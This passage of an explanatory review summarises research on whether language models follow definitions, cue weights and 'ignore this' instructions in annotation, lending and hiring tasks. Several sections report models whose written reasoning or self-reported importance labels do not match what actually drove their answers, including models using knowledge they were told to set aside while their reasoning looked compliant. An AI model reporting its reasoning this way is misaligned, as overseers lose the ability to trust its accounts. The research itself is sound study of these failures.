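The researchers asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the comments showed no such relationship with accuracy. The correlation is consistent with the idea that a definition works best when it matches the model's existing concept of toxicity,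 but it does not prove that this concept causes the model's errors.

Adding the correct definition to the prompt raised average accuracy by only about two points. Casanova and colleagues also calculated how often definitions, demonstrations or both corrected an answer that was wrong without them:

$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the fuller prompt} \mid \text{wrong without it})$$

The overall rate was 34.8 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for errors made with more than 90 percent confidence. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, because a model that applies a definition correctly will still be marked wrong if people labelled the comment against their own definition.

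The researchers then gave the models definitions from other datasets, and the predictions shifted in the expected direction. The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few comments when given definitions of hate speech that require an attack on a protected group, and about 9 to 13 points too many when given broad definitions of toxicity. The models therefore responded to what the definitions covered, although the audits with rearranged names might suggest otherwise. It is harder to tell whether the predictions shifted far enough, because nobody had relabelled the comments under the substituted definitions.

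The models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent whichever definition the prompt contained. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but note that the models may only be reporting how sure they are, given the instruction. Either way, a lender who pastes the wrong definition into a prompt cannot rely on a drop in confidence to reveal the mistake.

### When the codebook is incomplete

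Models may also disagree with human labels because the codebook leaves out conventions that the human coders learned in training sessions and discussions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give the example of a codebook for how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions. After several rounds of training, the original coders had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43.

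Most of the studies replicated in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had not published their codebooks, so researchers reconstructed codebooks from journal articles with the help of GPT-5.5.

Tai and Li propose an audit that separates the possible causes. They find the categories with the worst errors, read five to ten documents for each error pattern, and check whether the written rule settles the case. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the error is the model's. If the rule supports the model's answer, or if people labelled similar documents inconsistently, the label is suspect. A gap or contradiction that clearer wording could fix is a codebook defect. The remaining cases would need a new decision about what the category means.

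On BFRS, Tai and Li traced many errors by Llama-3.3-70B to the entries for "assassination" and "other". An assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification also applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added the targeting condition to the clarification and stated when to use "other". On 1,045 new documents, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for "riot" rose from 0.73 to 0.77 although its entry had not changed, because the old wording of "other" had led the model to put reports of riots there. They left another weak category unchanged because people had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

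Wording that improves one model's results can worsen another's. The changes to BFRS also helped Gemma-4-31B, but when Tai and Li revised the credit-claiming codebook based on Gemma's errors, Gemma's results improved and Llama's got worse. They also point out that higher agreement with the human labels does not prove that a revision is right, because it may only bring the codebook closer to the original coders' unwritten habits.

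Incomplete codebooks do not adequately explain all of the audit results, though they can explain much ordinary inaccuracy, and a vague definition gives a model more reason to rely on the name. Mistral-7B reached a weighted F1 of about 0.55 on political violence with the original codebook, so the text was clear enough for moderate success, yet definition adherence was only 13 percent after the names were moved. The results with He and colleagues' neutral labels also support this, since the models did fairly well with almost nothing but the definitions.

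More capable models may hide gaps in a codebook by filling them in. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models had to spot falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one that lacked an essential condition and supplied that condition in its written reasoning. A lender might like a model that can guess what a sloppy policy means, but the model's answers would not show that the policy needs correcting.

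### What larger and newer models do

The audits by Mishra and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Halterman and Keith all used small or mid-sized open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Evidence on stronger models comes mostly from simpler or less direct tests.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. They rearranged the definitions among three labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If they scored the answers against the usual labels, as their conclusions suggest, a model that followed the new definitions would have averaged about −0.2. When the definitions were plainly false, GPT-4 declined to answer, which at least alerts the user to the conflict.

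Current models do much better when a prompt redefines a single word. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this on 1,244 questions in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0 percent. When the researchers removed the redefinition, both models returned to the usual meaning about 98 percent of the time, so the definition clearly determined their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a recent model, followed the stated meaning in only 63.0 percent of the questions.

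Earlier in the year, *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reported that three frontier models kept reverting to the standard meanings of logical operators that the prompt had redefined. That test had only 30 tasks, all designed as traps.

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested complete codebooks on three tasks from experimental economics. Four models, including GPT-5.4, agreed with human coders 82 to 88 percent of the time. Changes in format and wording had no significant effect on GPT-5.4, which suggests that strong models are less sensitive to such changes than the ones He and colleagues tested. Detailed instructions helped most with a technical concept that probably appears rarely in training data. However, the researchers kept only the texts on which two people had agreed, which removes the hardest cases, and they never tested a definition that conflicted with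 its category's name. A frontier model that follows one redefined word almost perfectly might also follow a codebook with 49 rearranged entries, but these experiments do not test that.

A model that follows the definitions it is given can still fall back on a word's ordinary meaning when the definition is missing. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about an invented vocabulary and withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on common words with new meanings (44 percent wrong) than on made-up words (25 percent wrong). Supplying the definitions raised its overall accuracy from 70 to 97 percent.

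The same thing happens with real contracts. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged what the distributor had to report until it was given that definition. Many business systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

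## Instructions about what to weigh and what to leave out

In two lines of the instruction, the lender tells the model to count the payment record twice as heavily as employment and to disregard the neighbourhood. A model can apply every definition correctly and still get these wrong, and most individual decisions would not reveal the error. For example, an applicant with a spotless payment record and a long job history deserves approval under any sensible weighting.

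### How different weights produce the same decisions

A regression on many decisions can recover a decision-maker's cue weights, but a comparison of outcomes alone can miss large differences between them. Suppose two lenders score applicants on payment record and employment, each measured on the same scale, and approve the top half. One uses weights of (2, 1) and the other (1, 2). If the two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the lenders' scores is

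$$r = \frac{4 + 5\rho}{5 + 4\rho}$$

and if the inputs follow a normal distribution, the lenders agree on a share $1 - \arccos(r)/\pi$ of applicants. With unrelated inputs, that is about 80 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 93 percent. At that correlation, even a lender who looks only at the payment record and one who looks only at employment would agree about 80 percent of the time. Their disagreements involve applicants who are better on one input than the other, and those are the applicants for whom the lender wrote down a weighting in the first place.

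Correlated inputs also make the weights harder to recover, because a regression cannot easily separate the effects of two inputs that usually change together. A tester who can invent applications should therefore vary the inputs independently.

*JudgeProfile* compared how 19 language models judge which of two answers is better. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time about which answer had more of a particular quality, such as clarity or detail. Much of their disagreement therefore came from how they weighed the qualities. They agreed less often on some of the qualities that mattered most, including factual accuracy at 64 percent, so they also assessed the qualities themselves somewhat differently.

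Naming criteria in a prompt does not determine how much weight a model gives each one. When Qwen3.5-4B was given a list of six criteria, its choices became more accurate, but its fitted weights for the criteria moved further from the target. This hardly counts as disobedience, because the list did not say how much each criterion should count.

### A court's weights in the prompt

Weller and Barkett told models how much each input should count. They took 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. A model coded each case into 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay and access to a lawyer. Weller and Barkett used the rulings to estimate how much weight the court gave each feature. They then had ten models decide the same cases, first without guidance and then with a prompt that described each feature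 as a strong, moderate or weak indicator.

Without guidance, the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's ranged from −0.211 to 0.844. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted this similarity. When the prompt included the court's weights, similarity rose for eight of the ten models, but the increase was statistically significant for only three.

| Model | Without the court's weights | Change | With them |
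|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | +0.906 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | +0.682 | 0.625 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.592 | +0.176 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 (not significant) | 0.824 | +0.045 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (not significant) | 0.844 | +0.045 | 0.889 |

The last two models had little room to improve, but that does not explain why Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2, which also started near zero, made no significant gain. The result for GPT-5.4-nano is still good evidence that an instruction can change how even a small, cheap model weighs its inputs.

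In another version, Weller and Barkett showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.755. The feedback made Grok 4.1 Fast worse, lowering its score by 0.346 from 0.842, when its weights had already been close to the court's.

### A bank's weights in the prompt

The same method mostly failed on the German credit applications. Without guidance, similarity to the bank's weights ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. Describing the bank's weights raised similarity for all five models, but never above 0.21. Accuracy remained near chance, while a regression fitted to the bank's decisions was 71.5 percent accurate.

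Each model evidently had a stable policy that differed from the bank's. From the inputs, a regression could predict each model's unguided decisions with a score of 0.907 to 0.944, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.776 for the bank's own decisions. Feedback on how the models weighted the inputs did not help much here either. When Weller and Barkett told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved fewer applicants than the bank, which had rated 70 percent as good risks, Grok's approval rate rose from 37.5 percent to 99.5 percent.

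Some of the bank's weights did get through. The table shows the average relative weight that the five models gave to several inputs.

| Input | Without the bank's weights | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Loan duration | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Credit amount | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Personal status and sex | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Foreign-worker status | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The bank's weights were 0.16 for personal status and sex, and 0.13 for foreign-worker status. The models' weights for both started lower and moved no closer to the bank's. For foreign-worker status, four of the five models moved further away.

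### Is the resistance a failure or a merit?

This is a failure by the definition of instruction faithfulness, because the prompt described how the bank weighed its inputs and the models weighed them differently. But few people would want the models to follow the bank's weighting, because its decisions date from decades ago and may have disadvantaged women and foreigners, and a lender that copied them today could break the law. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have learned that sex and nationality should not drive credit decisions, and that this knowledge competes with the prompt.

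They also suggest that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary weighting, whether or not it is ethical. Their data cannot rule this out, partly because the models did so badly at the task overall. The most useful comparison would be with employment, property and housing, to which the bank gave weights of 0.16 or 0.17. If the models also failed to use those inputs, they may have picked up the strongest signals in the prompt and missed the moderate ones.

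The fall in the foreign-worker weight is harder to explain that way. The weights are relative, so more weight on the checking account lowers every other weight, but that would also have lowered the weight on personal status and sex, which barely changed. A model that overlooked the bank's use of foreign-worker status should have left that weight unchanged. Some active resistance therefore seems likely for this input, while the result for personal status and sex fits either oversight or resistance.

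Even if the resistance is desirable, the lender may not notice it. Weller and Barkett had the models label how important each input was. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although the fitted weight for that input dropped from 0.15 to 0.03 when the prompt included the bank's weights. Someone reading the labels would conclude that the model relied heavily on an input it hardly used.

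People are not very good at reporting their own weights either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research on human judges and describes their self-insight as real but partial. It adds that a mismatch can arise because the judge is inconsistent or the analyst measured something different from what the judge had in mind. The mismatch in Claude's labels therefore does not prove concealment.

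### What a linear model of decisions misses

Fitting a weight to each input assumes that the input pushes the decision up or down by a constant amount, but many written rules do not work like that. The lender's rule excludes anyone whose debt ratio is above 40 percent. A regression would summarise this as a large negative weight on the debt ratio, and could give much the same weight to a model that penalises debt gradually. But the gradual policy might approve an applicant at 42 percent with a perfect payment record, whom the lender's rule would exclude.

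Linear weights also miss interactions, such as considering employment only when the payment record is short. Weller and Barkett acknowledge this and add that the weights cannot include inputs that nobody coded. They treat high similarity as a proxy for a similar decision process, which seems right.

Low cosine similarity can also be misleading. Random error in either set of fitted weights tends to pull the cosine towards zero, and the bank's weights come from decisions that the inputs predict only moderately well, so some of the gap between the models and the bank may be noise. Comparing a model's similarity to the bank with and without the instruction avoids part of this problem, because the bank's fitted weights are the same in both cases.

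### Telling a model to forget recent events

An instruction to disregard an input requires the model to give it zero weight. This is easier to test than an instruction to weigh one input twice as much as another, because the tester can change the input and see whether the answer changes. Testing is harder when the model must disregard something it learned in training, because the tester can't easily remove that knowledge for comparison.

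Forecasting researchers would like to test models on past events by telling them to ignore what they know about later ones, instead of waiting years for new events to unfold. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using nine models and 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers. Others were settled after every model's training data ended.

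They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, models should do about equally well on both sets of questions. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in scores between the two sets. It closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain so much about elections and wars.

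Some of the remaining gap could exist even if a model followed its instructions perfectly, because events in 2025 are harder to predict from January 2023 than events later in 2023. Human forecasters did almost equally well on the two sets (0.232 and 0.243), but their forecasts came from the first two weeks after each question opened, so they never had to predict that far ahead.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this objection. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September of that year. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have known about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. DeepSeek was apparently using knowledge that the prompt had told it to set aside.

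Writing out the reasoning made little difference once the prompt contained the date instruction. The three reasoning models had larger gaps than the six other models, at 0.086 compared with 0.064 for direct answers and 0.097 compared with 0.067 with written reasoning. Yet 98.8 percent of their written reasoning did not mention later events, slightly more than the 98.2 percent for the others. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write arguments that look compliant for answers they have already learned. A simpler possibility is that these models have memorized more and so have more to suppress. Comparing the share of the gap that the instruction closed in each group would help to distinguish these explanations.

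Occasionally the violation was obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. In most cases, however, a reader checking the reasoning for forbidden facts would have found none.

### Telling a model to ignore race or sex

In lending, a short instruction has reduced racial bias in models' recommendations. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave models real American mortgage applications and varied only the stated race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for identical white applicants, and 13.3 points less often when credit scores were low. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher for the same chance of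 approval. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap. It also cut the gap in recommended interest rates from 35 to 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so race still had some influence on the rates.

Hiring tests suggest that anti-bias instructions that work in a simple prompt can fail in a more detailed one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four anti-bias instructions of increasing length. With short, generic prompts, the differences in interview rates between otherwise identical candidates nearly vanished. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added a company's name, location and culture description. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when the details were about Meta. The gap for Mistral Small,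 an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points.

Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps in the three commercial models, but the gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

In these tests, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, whereas Bowen and colleagues found the opposite racial gap in lending. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they removed those statements. The racial bias varies with the task, so an instruction to ignore race cannot correct it by pushing every decision in the same direction.

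Instructions to ignore protected characteristics can also have large side effects. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked three models whether each of 1,000 defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. They added a prompt saying that discrimination is illegal and that the model must ignore protected characteristics. Researchers at Anthropic had found this prompt useful with a Claude model.

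The results varied by model. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama 3.2 began predicting far fewer new crimes, and its accuracy fell in almost every version of the experiment, half of which never mentioned race. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants but less accurate for Black ones. Refusals also became more common, and high refusal rates occurred more often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

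The wording may explain some of this. "Protected characteristics" is broader than race, and in one answer GPT-4o said that the defendant's age could not influence its decision either. A user who wanted age to count, as many people predicting reoffending would, would unintentionally have told the model to ignore it. The prompt should name the inputs to ignore instead of relying on the model to work out which ones the law protects.

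Other results are similarly mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested prompts in Dutch and English. The best prompt combined rules, a role and step-by-step guidance, and reduced the largest gap between groups by 27 percent on average. Prompts of this kind are worth trying, but a good result with one model or task is weak evidence that they will work with another.

### Supplying a direction instead of a prohibition

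Telling a model what to prefer works much better than telling it to have no preference. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this with simulated customers in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. Their prompts described a person as liking or disliking risk, then asked for an unrelated choice, such as between a bright orange and a grey phone case. When the prompt gave only the person's attitude to risk, changing that attitude also changed the choice of colour. Nothing in the prompt ruled this out, so it isn't a failure to follow instructions.

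They then added a statement about colour and tested five open models on 477 constructed scenarios. They counted a scenario as affected if changing the person's attitude to risk moved the probability of an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. Depending on the model, 0 to 3.6 percent of scenarios were affected when the prompt described a strong preference for muted or bright colours, compared with 37.7 to 76.3 percent when it stated that the person had no preference. Explicit prohibitions and limits on what the risk description should affect did not reliably prevent this effect.

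An investment test shows how this could distort an important result. Simulated customers chose between a volatile and a stable fund, and the prompt stated that brochure colours were random. Changing a customer's attitude to risk raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the bright brochure, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models had large differences of this kind, and an explicit instruction to ignore the colours did not remove them.

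The models understood the instruction at least well enough to repeat it. Two of the affected models correctly reported at least 97 percent of the time that the person had no colour preference. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in 500 constructed scenarios, where whether a model identified a piece of evidence often didn't match whether that evidence influenced it. Asking a model whether an input is relevant is therefore a poor test of whether the model will disregard it.

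Ren and colleagues also studied why an instruction works inside the models. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the prompt. When they stopped the models from attending to the risk description while comparing the options, its unwanted influence fell by 72 to 88 percent. A stated colour preference worked mainly by pushing the models strongly towards one option, not by redirecting attention, so the risk description had little effect on the choice. A statement of no preference does not add this push.

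Blocking the attention also disabled the risk description where it was supposed to matter. The direction had a drawback too: with one model, a stated preference in one direction reduced the intended effect of the risk description to 82 percent of its normal size.

No direction is acceptable for race, because telling the model to favour one group would replace one bias with another. The finding is more useful when an instruction has a natural default. For example, a lender could write "if the job history is missing, treat it as two years" instead of "do not hold a missing job history against the applicant". This resembles the statements that worked for Ren and colleagues, though they tested simulated preferences, not credit decisions.

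### Why leaving information out is different

If the prompt does not contain the neighbourhood, the model's answer can depend on it only through whatever the other inputs reveal. If the prompt contains it along with an instruction to ignore it, the model has to process the information and then produce the answer it would have given without it. Let $x$ be the rest of the application, $z$ the information to ignore, $I$ the instruction, and $f$ the model's score for approval. There are two standards the model might meet:

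$$f(x, z, I) = f(x, z', I) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x, z, I) = f(x)$$

The left-hand equation requires the same answer for any two values of $z$, such as two races. The right-hand one is stricter and requires the answer the model would have given without seeing $z$. A model that approved everyone whenever a prompt mentioned race would satisfy the left-hand equation but not the right-hand one. The lending and hiring tests measured gaps between groups, so they tested only the left-hand equation.

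Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested both. They used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that differed in the person's race and sex, and one that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between a model's answer to a version with race and sex and its answer to the version without them, in log odds of "yes" over "no". Zero means the model answered as if it had never seen the person's race and sex.

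| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and sex | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but each one moved the answers further from those the models gave when they could not see race or sex. When told to ignore race and sex, both models became more likely to say yes to everyone. Even with a redacted copy of the case in the conversation, they answered differently than they would have from that copy alone.

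These distances do not measure how many decisions changed, since a model whose log odds fall from 12 to 8 still answers "yes" with near certainty. Adding any sentence to a prompt may also shift the odds a little. Neither point explains why asking the model to imagine not knowing was so much worse than giving no such instruction.

Mallari and colleagues saw a seemingly similar effect when they added photographs to the defendants' descriptions. Predictions changed about as much with a blank placeholder as with a photograph of a face, so the presence of an image seemed to matter more than its content. However, they told the models to act as a judge only in the photo experiments, and that instruction could have caused the change.

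Christian and Mazor let the model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the copy's answer, which the removed details could not affect. When told to ignore race and sex, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24 percent of cases, and a third of its redacted prompts still contained a gendered pronoun. A lender with structured data can do better by deleting those fields before giving the data to the model.

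Deletion can fail because other inputs may reveal what the lender removed. Bowen and colleagues still found racial gaps when they replaced the stated race with names or cities that suggested it. When Karvonen and Marks anonymised résumés but added membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones. The colleges may differ in other ways, such as prestige, but editing the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

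Unequal outcomes after deletion do not prove that a model has inferred race, though. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 applications and told the models not to judge on protected attributes. The racial group with the lowest rate of favourable scores still received them 64 to 81 percent as often as the group with the highest. The groups may have differed in relevant experience. The researchers also work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did better in the comparison. To find out whether a model uses race, a tester has to change only the signal of race.

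Even when that test finds no difference, the information may be available inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, that Gemma 3 made equal mortgage decisions for applicants with typically Black and typically white names. But when they amplified the internal difference between the two kinds of names and added it back at sensitive points in the model, nearly all the affected decisions reversed. They used up to 40 times the natural difference, so the result shows that the information could change decisions under interference, not that it normally does. It is still a reason to repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

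Sometimes a lender cannot delete an input because another part of the task needs it. For example, an address helps determine a property's value but also reveals its neighbourhood. The lender could use one request to estimate the value from the address and another to decide on the loan from that estimate alone. The model would then not have to ignore the address when making the decision, although the estimate may still carry some information about the neighbourhood.

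## Examples, earlier answers and other instructions that compete

Even when a lender's instruction is the only rule in the prompt, other text in the conversation can influence the model's answer. Demonstrations can influence it, as when relabelled examples outweighed a codebook's definitions. The model's earlier answers or a second instruction that doesn't fit with the first can also affect it.

### Why a model may copy what came before

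In most text, recent passages strongly predict what comes next. If a transcript opens with a request for answers in Russian but continues with forty answers in French, the next answer is probably in French too. A model learns to follow recent text in pretraining, and post-training does not erase this tendency.

Part of the mechanism is induction heads, components that detect an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If every reply in a conversation has been "deny", the marker that opens the model's turn has always come just before "deny", so these components make another "deny" more likely, whatever the next application contains.

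### One instruction against fifty answers

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many contrary answers in a conversation it takes for a model to stop following an instruction. The user's first message told the model how to answer every question, for example with the word "USA". Between 1 and 50 questions followed, each with a prewritten reply that looked like the model's own but broke the instruction, for example by answering "EU". The model then had to answer a new question itself.

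They tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each. Five instructions asked for a fixed word or sentence, and eight asked for a fuller response, such as a translation, some code or an answer in a casual tone. The table gives results for seven of the models from the paper's first version, with reasoning off for GPT-5.2. "Half" is the number of contrary answers at which compliance first fell to 50 percent or below.

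| Model | Fixed output: average | Half | Fuller response: average | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, a single contrary answer brought four of the 13 models down to 50 percent or less. The averages also understate the problem in long conversations, because seven of the 12 lengths had 11 or fewer contrary answers. A model that always complied at those lengths and never at longer ones would still average 58 percent.

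General ability did not predict resistance to fixed patterns. For fuller responses, models with higher IFBench scores tended to comply more, though the correlation of 0.55 narrowly missed statistical significance. Llama's results remain unexplained, but they show that a model can resist fifty contrary examples without being very large or using reasoning.

### Reasoning, and a wrong answer after it

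Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested it on. GPT-5.2 rose from 17 to 64 percent on fixed outputs and from 57 to 92 percent on fuller responses. The paper's main results give 10 percent instead of 17, but the gain is large either way. Hermes-4 70B, an open model, rose from 2 to 68 percent on fixed outputs and from 4 to 60 percent on fuller responses.

In one of the stranger remaining failures, Hermes wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and that every answer from then on should be "USA", then answered "EU". The reasoning was correct, so a lender who checked only that would have been falsely reassured about the answer.

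In another case, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 earlier replies were in French. Hermes identified the mismatch, went back and forth, and inferred that the user must have meant French. A person who has received 43 French translations without objecting may well be happy with French, so some of what the experiment counts as failure could be a reasonable guess about what the user wants.

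Camassa and Shiller tested this with the "USA" instruction by telling six models that the earlier replies were not their own. Compliance rose from 14 to 54 percent for Gemma-3 12B and from 8 to 35 percent for the 27B version, but only from 37 to 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 7 to 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A misunderstanding about the user's wishes therefore explains some of the copying, but apparently not most of it. Llama 3.3's compliance fell from 100 to 52 percent. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise, which seems unlikely for such a large drop.

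Asking the models to predict their own behaviour was not much use either. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14 percent of the time but did so 93 percent of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed some models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally complied 41 percent of the time, but 14 percent after making a prediction.

### Instructions that suit the model

Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked for. Averaged over all models, compliance was higher for "I love being helpful" (32 percent) than for "I hate being helpful" (18 percent), and higher for "The earth is round" (33 percent) than for "The earth is flat" (23 percent). Camassa and Shiller conclude that models resist the pattern longer when the instruction fits their trained values.

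When the instruction required the disagreeable sentence, the earlier replies contained the agreeable one, and vice versa. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give the agreeable or true sentence 87 percent of the time and the other instructions 6 percent of the time. If nearly all its failures repeated the pattern in the earlier replies, it gave the agreeable or true sentence about nine times in ten, whether the instruction or the pattern called for it. Its prior expectation seems to have affected its answers more than either the instruction or the pattern did.

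The effect was much less consistent for fuller responses. When the models had to express a liking or dislike of helpfulness within an answer, eight of the 13 complied more with the instruction to express liking, and five with the instruction to express dislike. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of rules given to coding agents, found a smaller but more consistent effect. All 12 models scored lower on rules that opposed their usual behaviour than on the rules as a whole, by 5.8 points on average. A language model judged most of the answers, so small differences between models mean little, but the lower scores on these rules are hard to dismiss because all 12 models showed them.

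### Labelling hundreds of cases in one conversation

Fuller responses were more resistant than fixed ones, either because the model had to engage with the question or because the earlier answers were more varied. Camassa and Shiller separated these explanations with two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" in a single word, after earlier replies that were all "economics". This task requires reading the question but produces repetitive output. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals or geography, which produces varied output without engaging with the question.

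| Average compliance | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify in one word | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |

Varied output accounted for most of the difference in Gemma and GPT-5.2, but Llama showed the opposite pattern. The paper suggests that induction heads copy single words more easily than varied sentences. This explanation fits the results for Gemma and GPT-5.2, but the experiments did not examine any model's internals.

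The classification test closely resembles a common way of using these models. A lender might paste in one application after another and collect "approve" or "deny" for each, until hundreds of one-word answers separate the instruction from the current case. Unlike the prewritten answers in the test, most of these are presumably right. Correct and varied labels demonstrate the rule and may even help the model follow it.

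Relying on earlier answers is risky when they stop being a good guide. A lender that approves 90 percent of applicants should expect about six runs of twenty or more approvals among 500 applications in random order, and the next application after such a run may deserve a denial. The model could also repeat an early mistake about how to treat self-employed applicants. If the lender raises the debt limit from 40 to 45 percent after the 200th case, the first 200 answers will still reflect the old limit.

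Other studies also find that earlier turns in a conversation can make models perform worse. In *IHEval* (2025), the average score for following a system message (the developer's standing instructions) fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, conflicted with that message. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* that models often solve a task from a single prompt but fail when the same information arrives over several turns. They attribute much of this to "self-anchored drift".

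Restating a rule appears to help for a while. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test called SEQUOR, in which models had to follow requirements over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11 percent from the first turn to the last when there was a single requirement, and by more than 38 percent when there were several. Replacing a requirement midway restored accuracy to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

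It is safest to label each application in a separate conversation that includes the full instruction. A lender that already labels in batches can rerun a hundred cases from late in a conversation, each on its own, and count how many answers change.

### When the system message and the user disagree

Many applications give a model instructions from two people. A bank's system message might set the debt limit at 40 percent, and a loan officer might then type "use 50 percent for this client". The rules OpenAI published for its models in 2024 gave precedence to the developer's message, here the bank's, and other model developers have adopted the same separation of roles.

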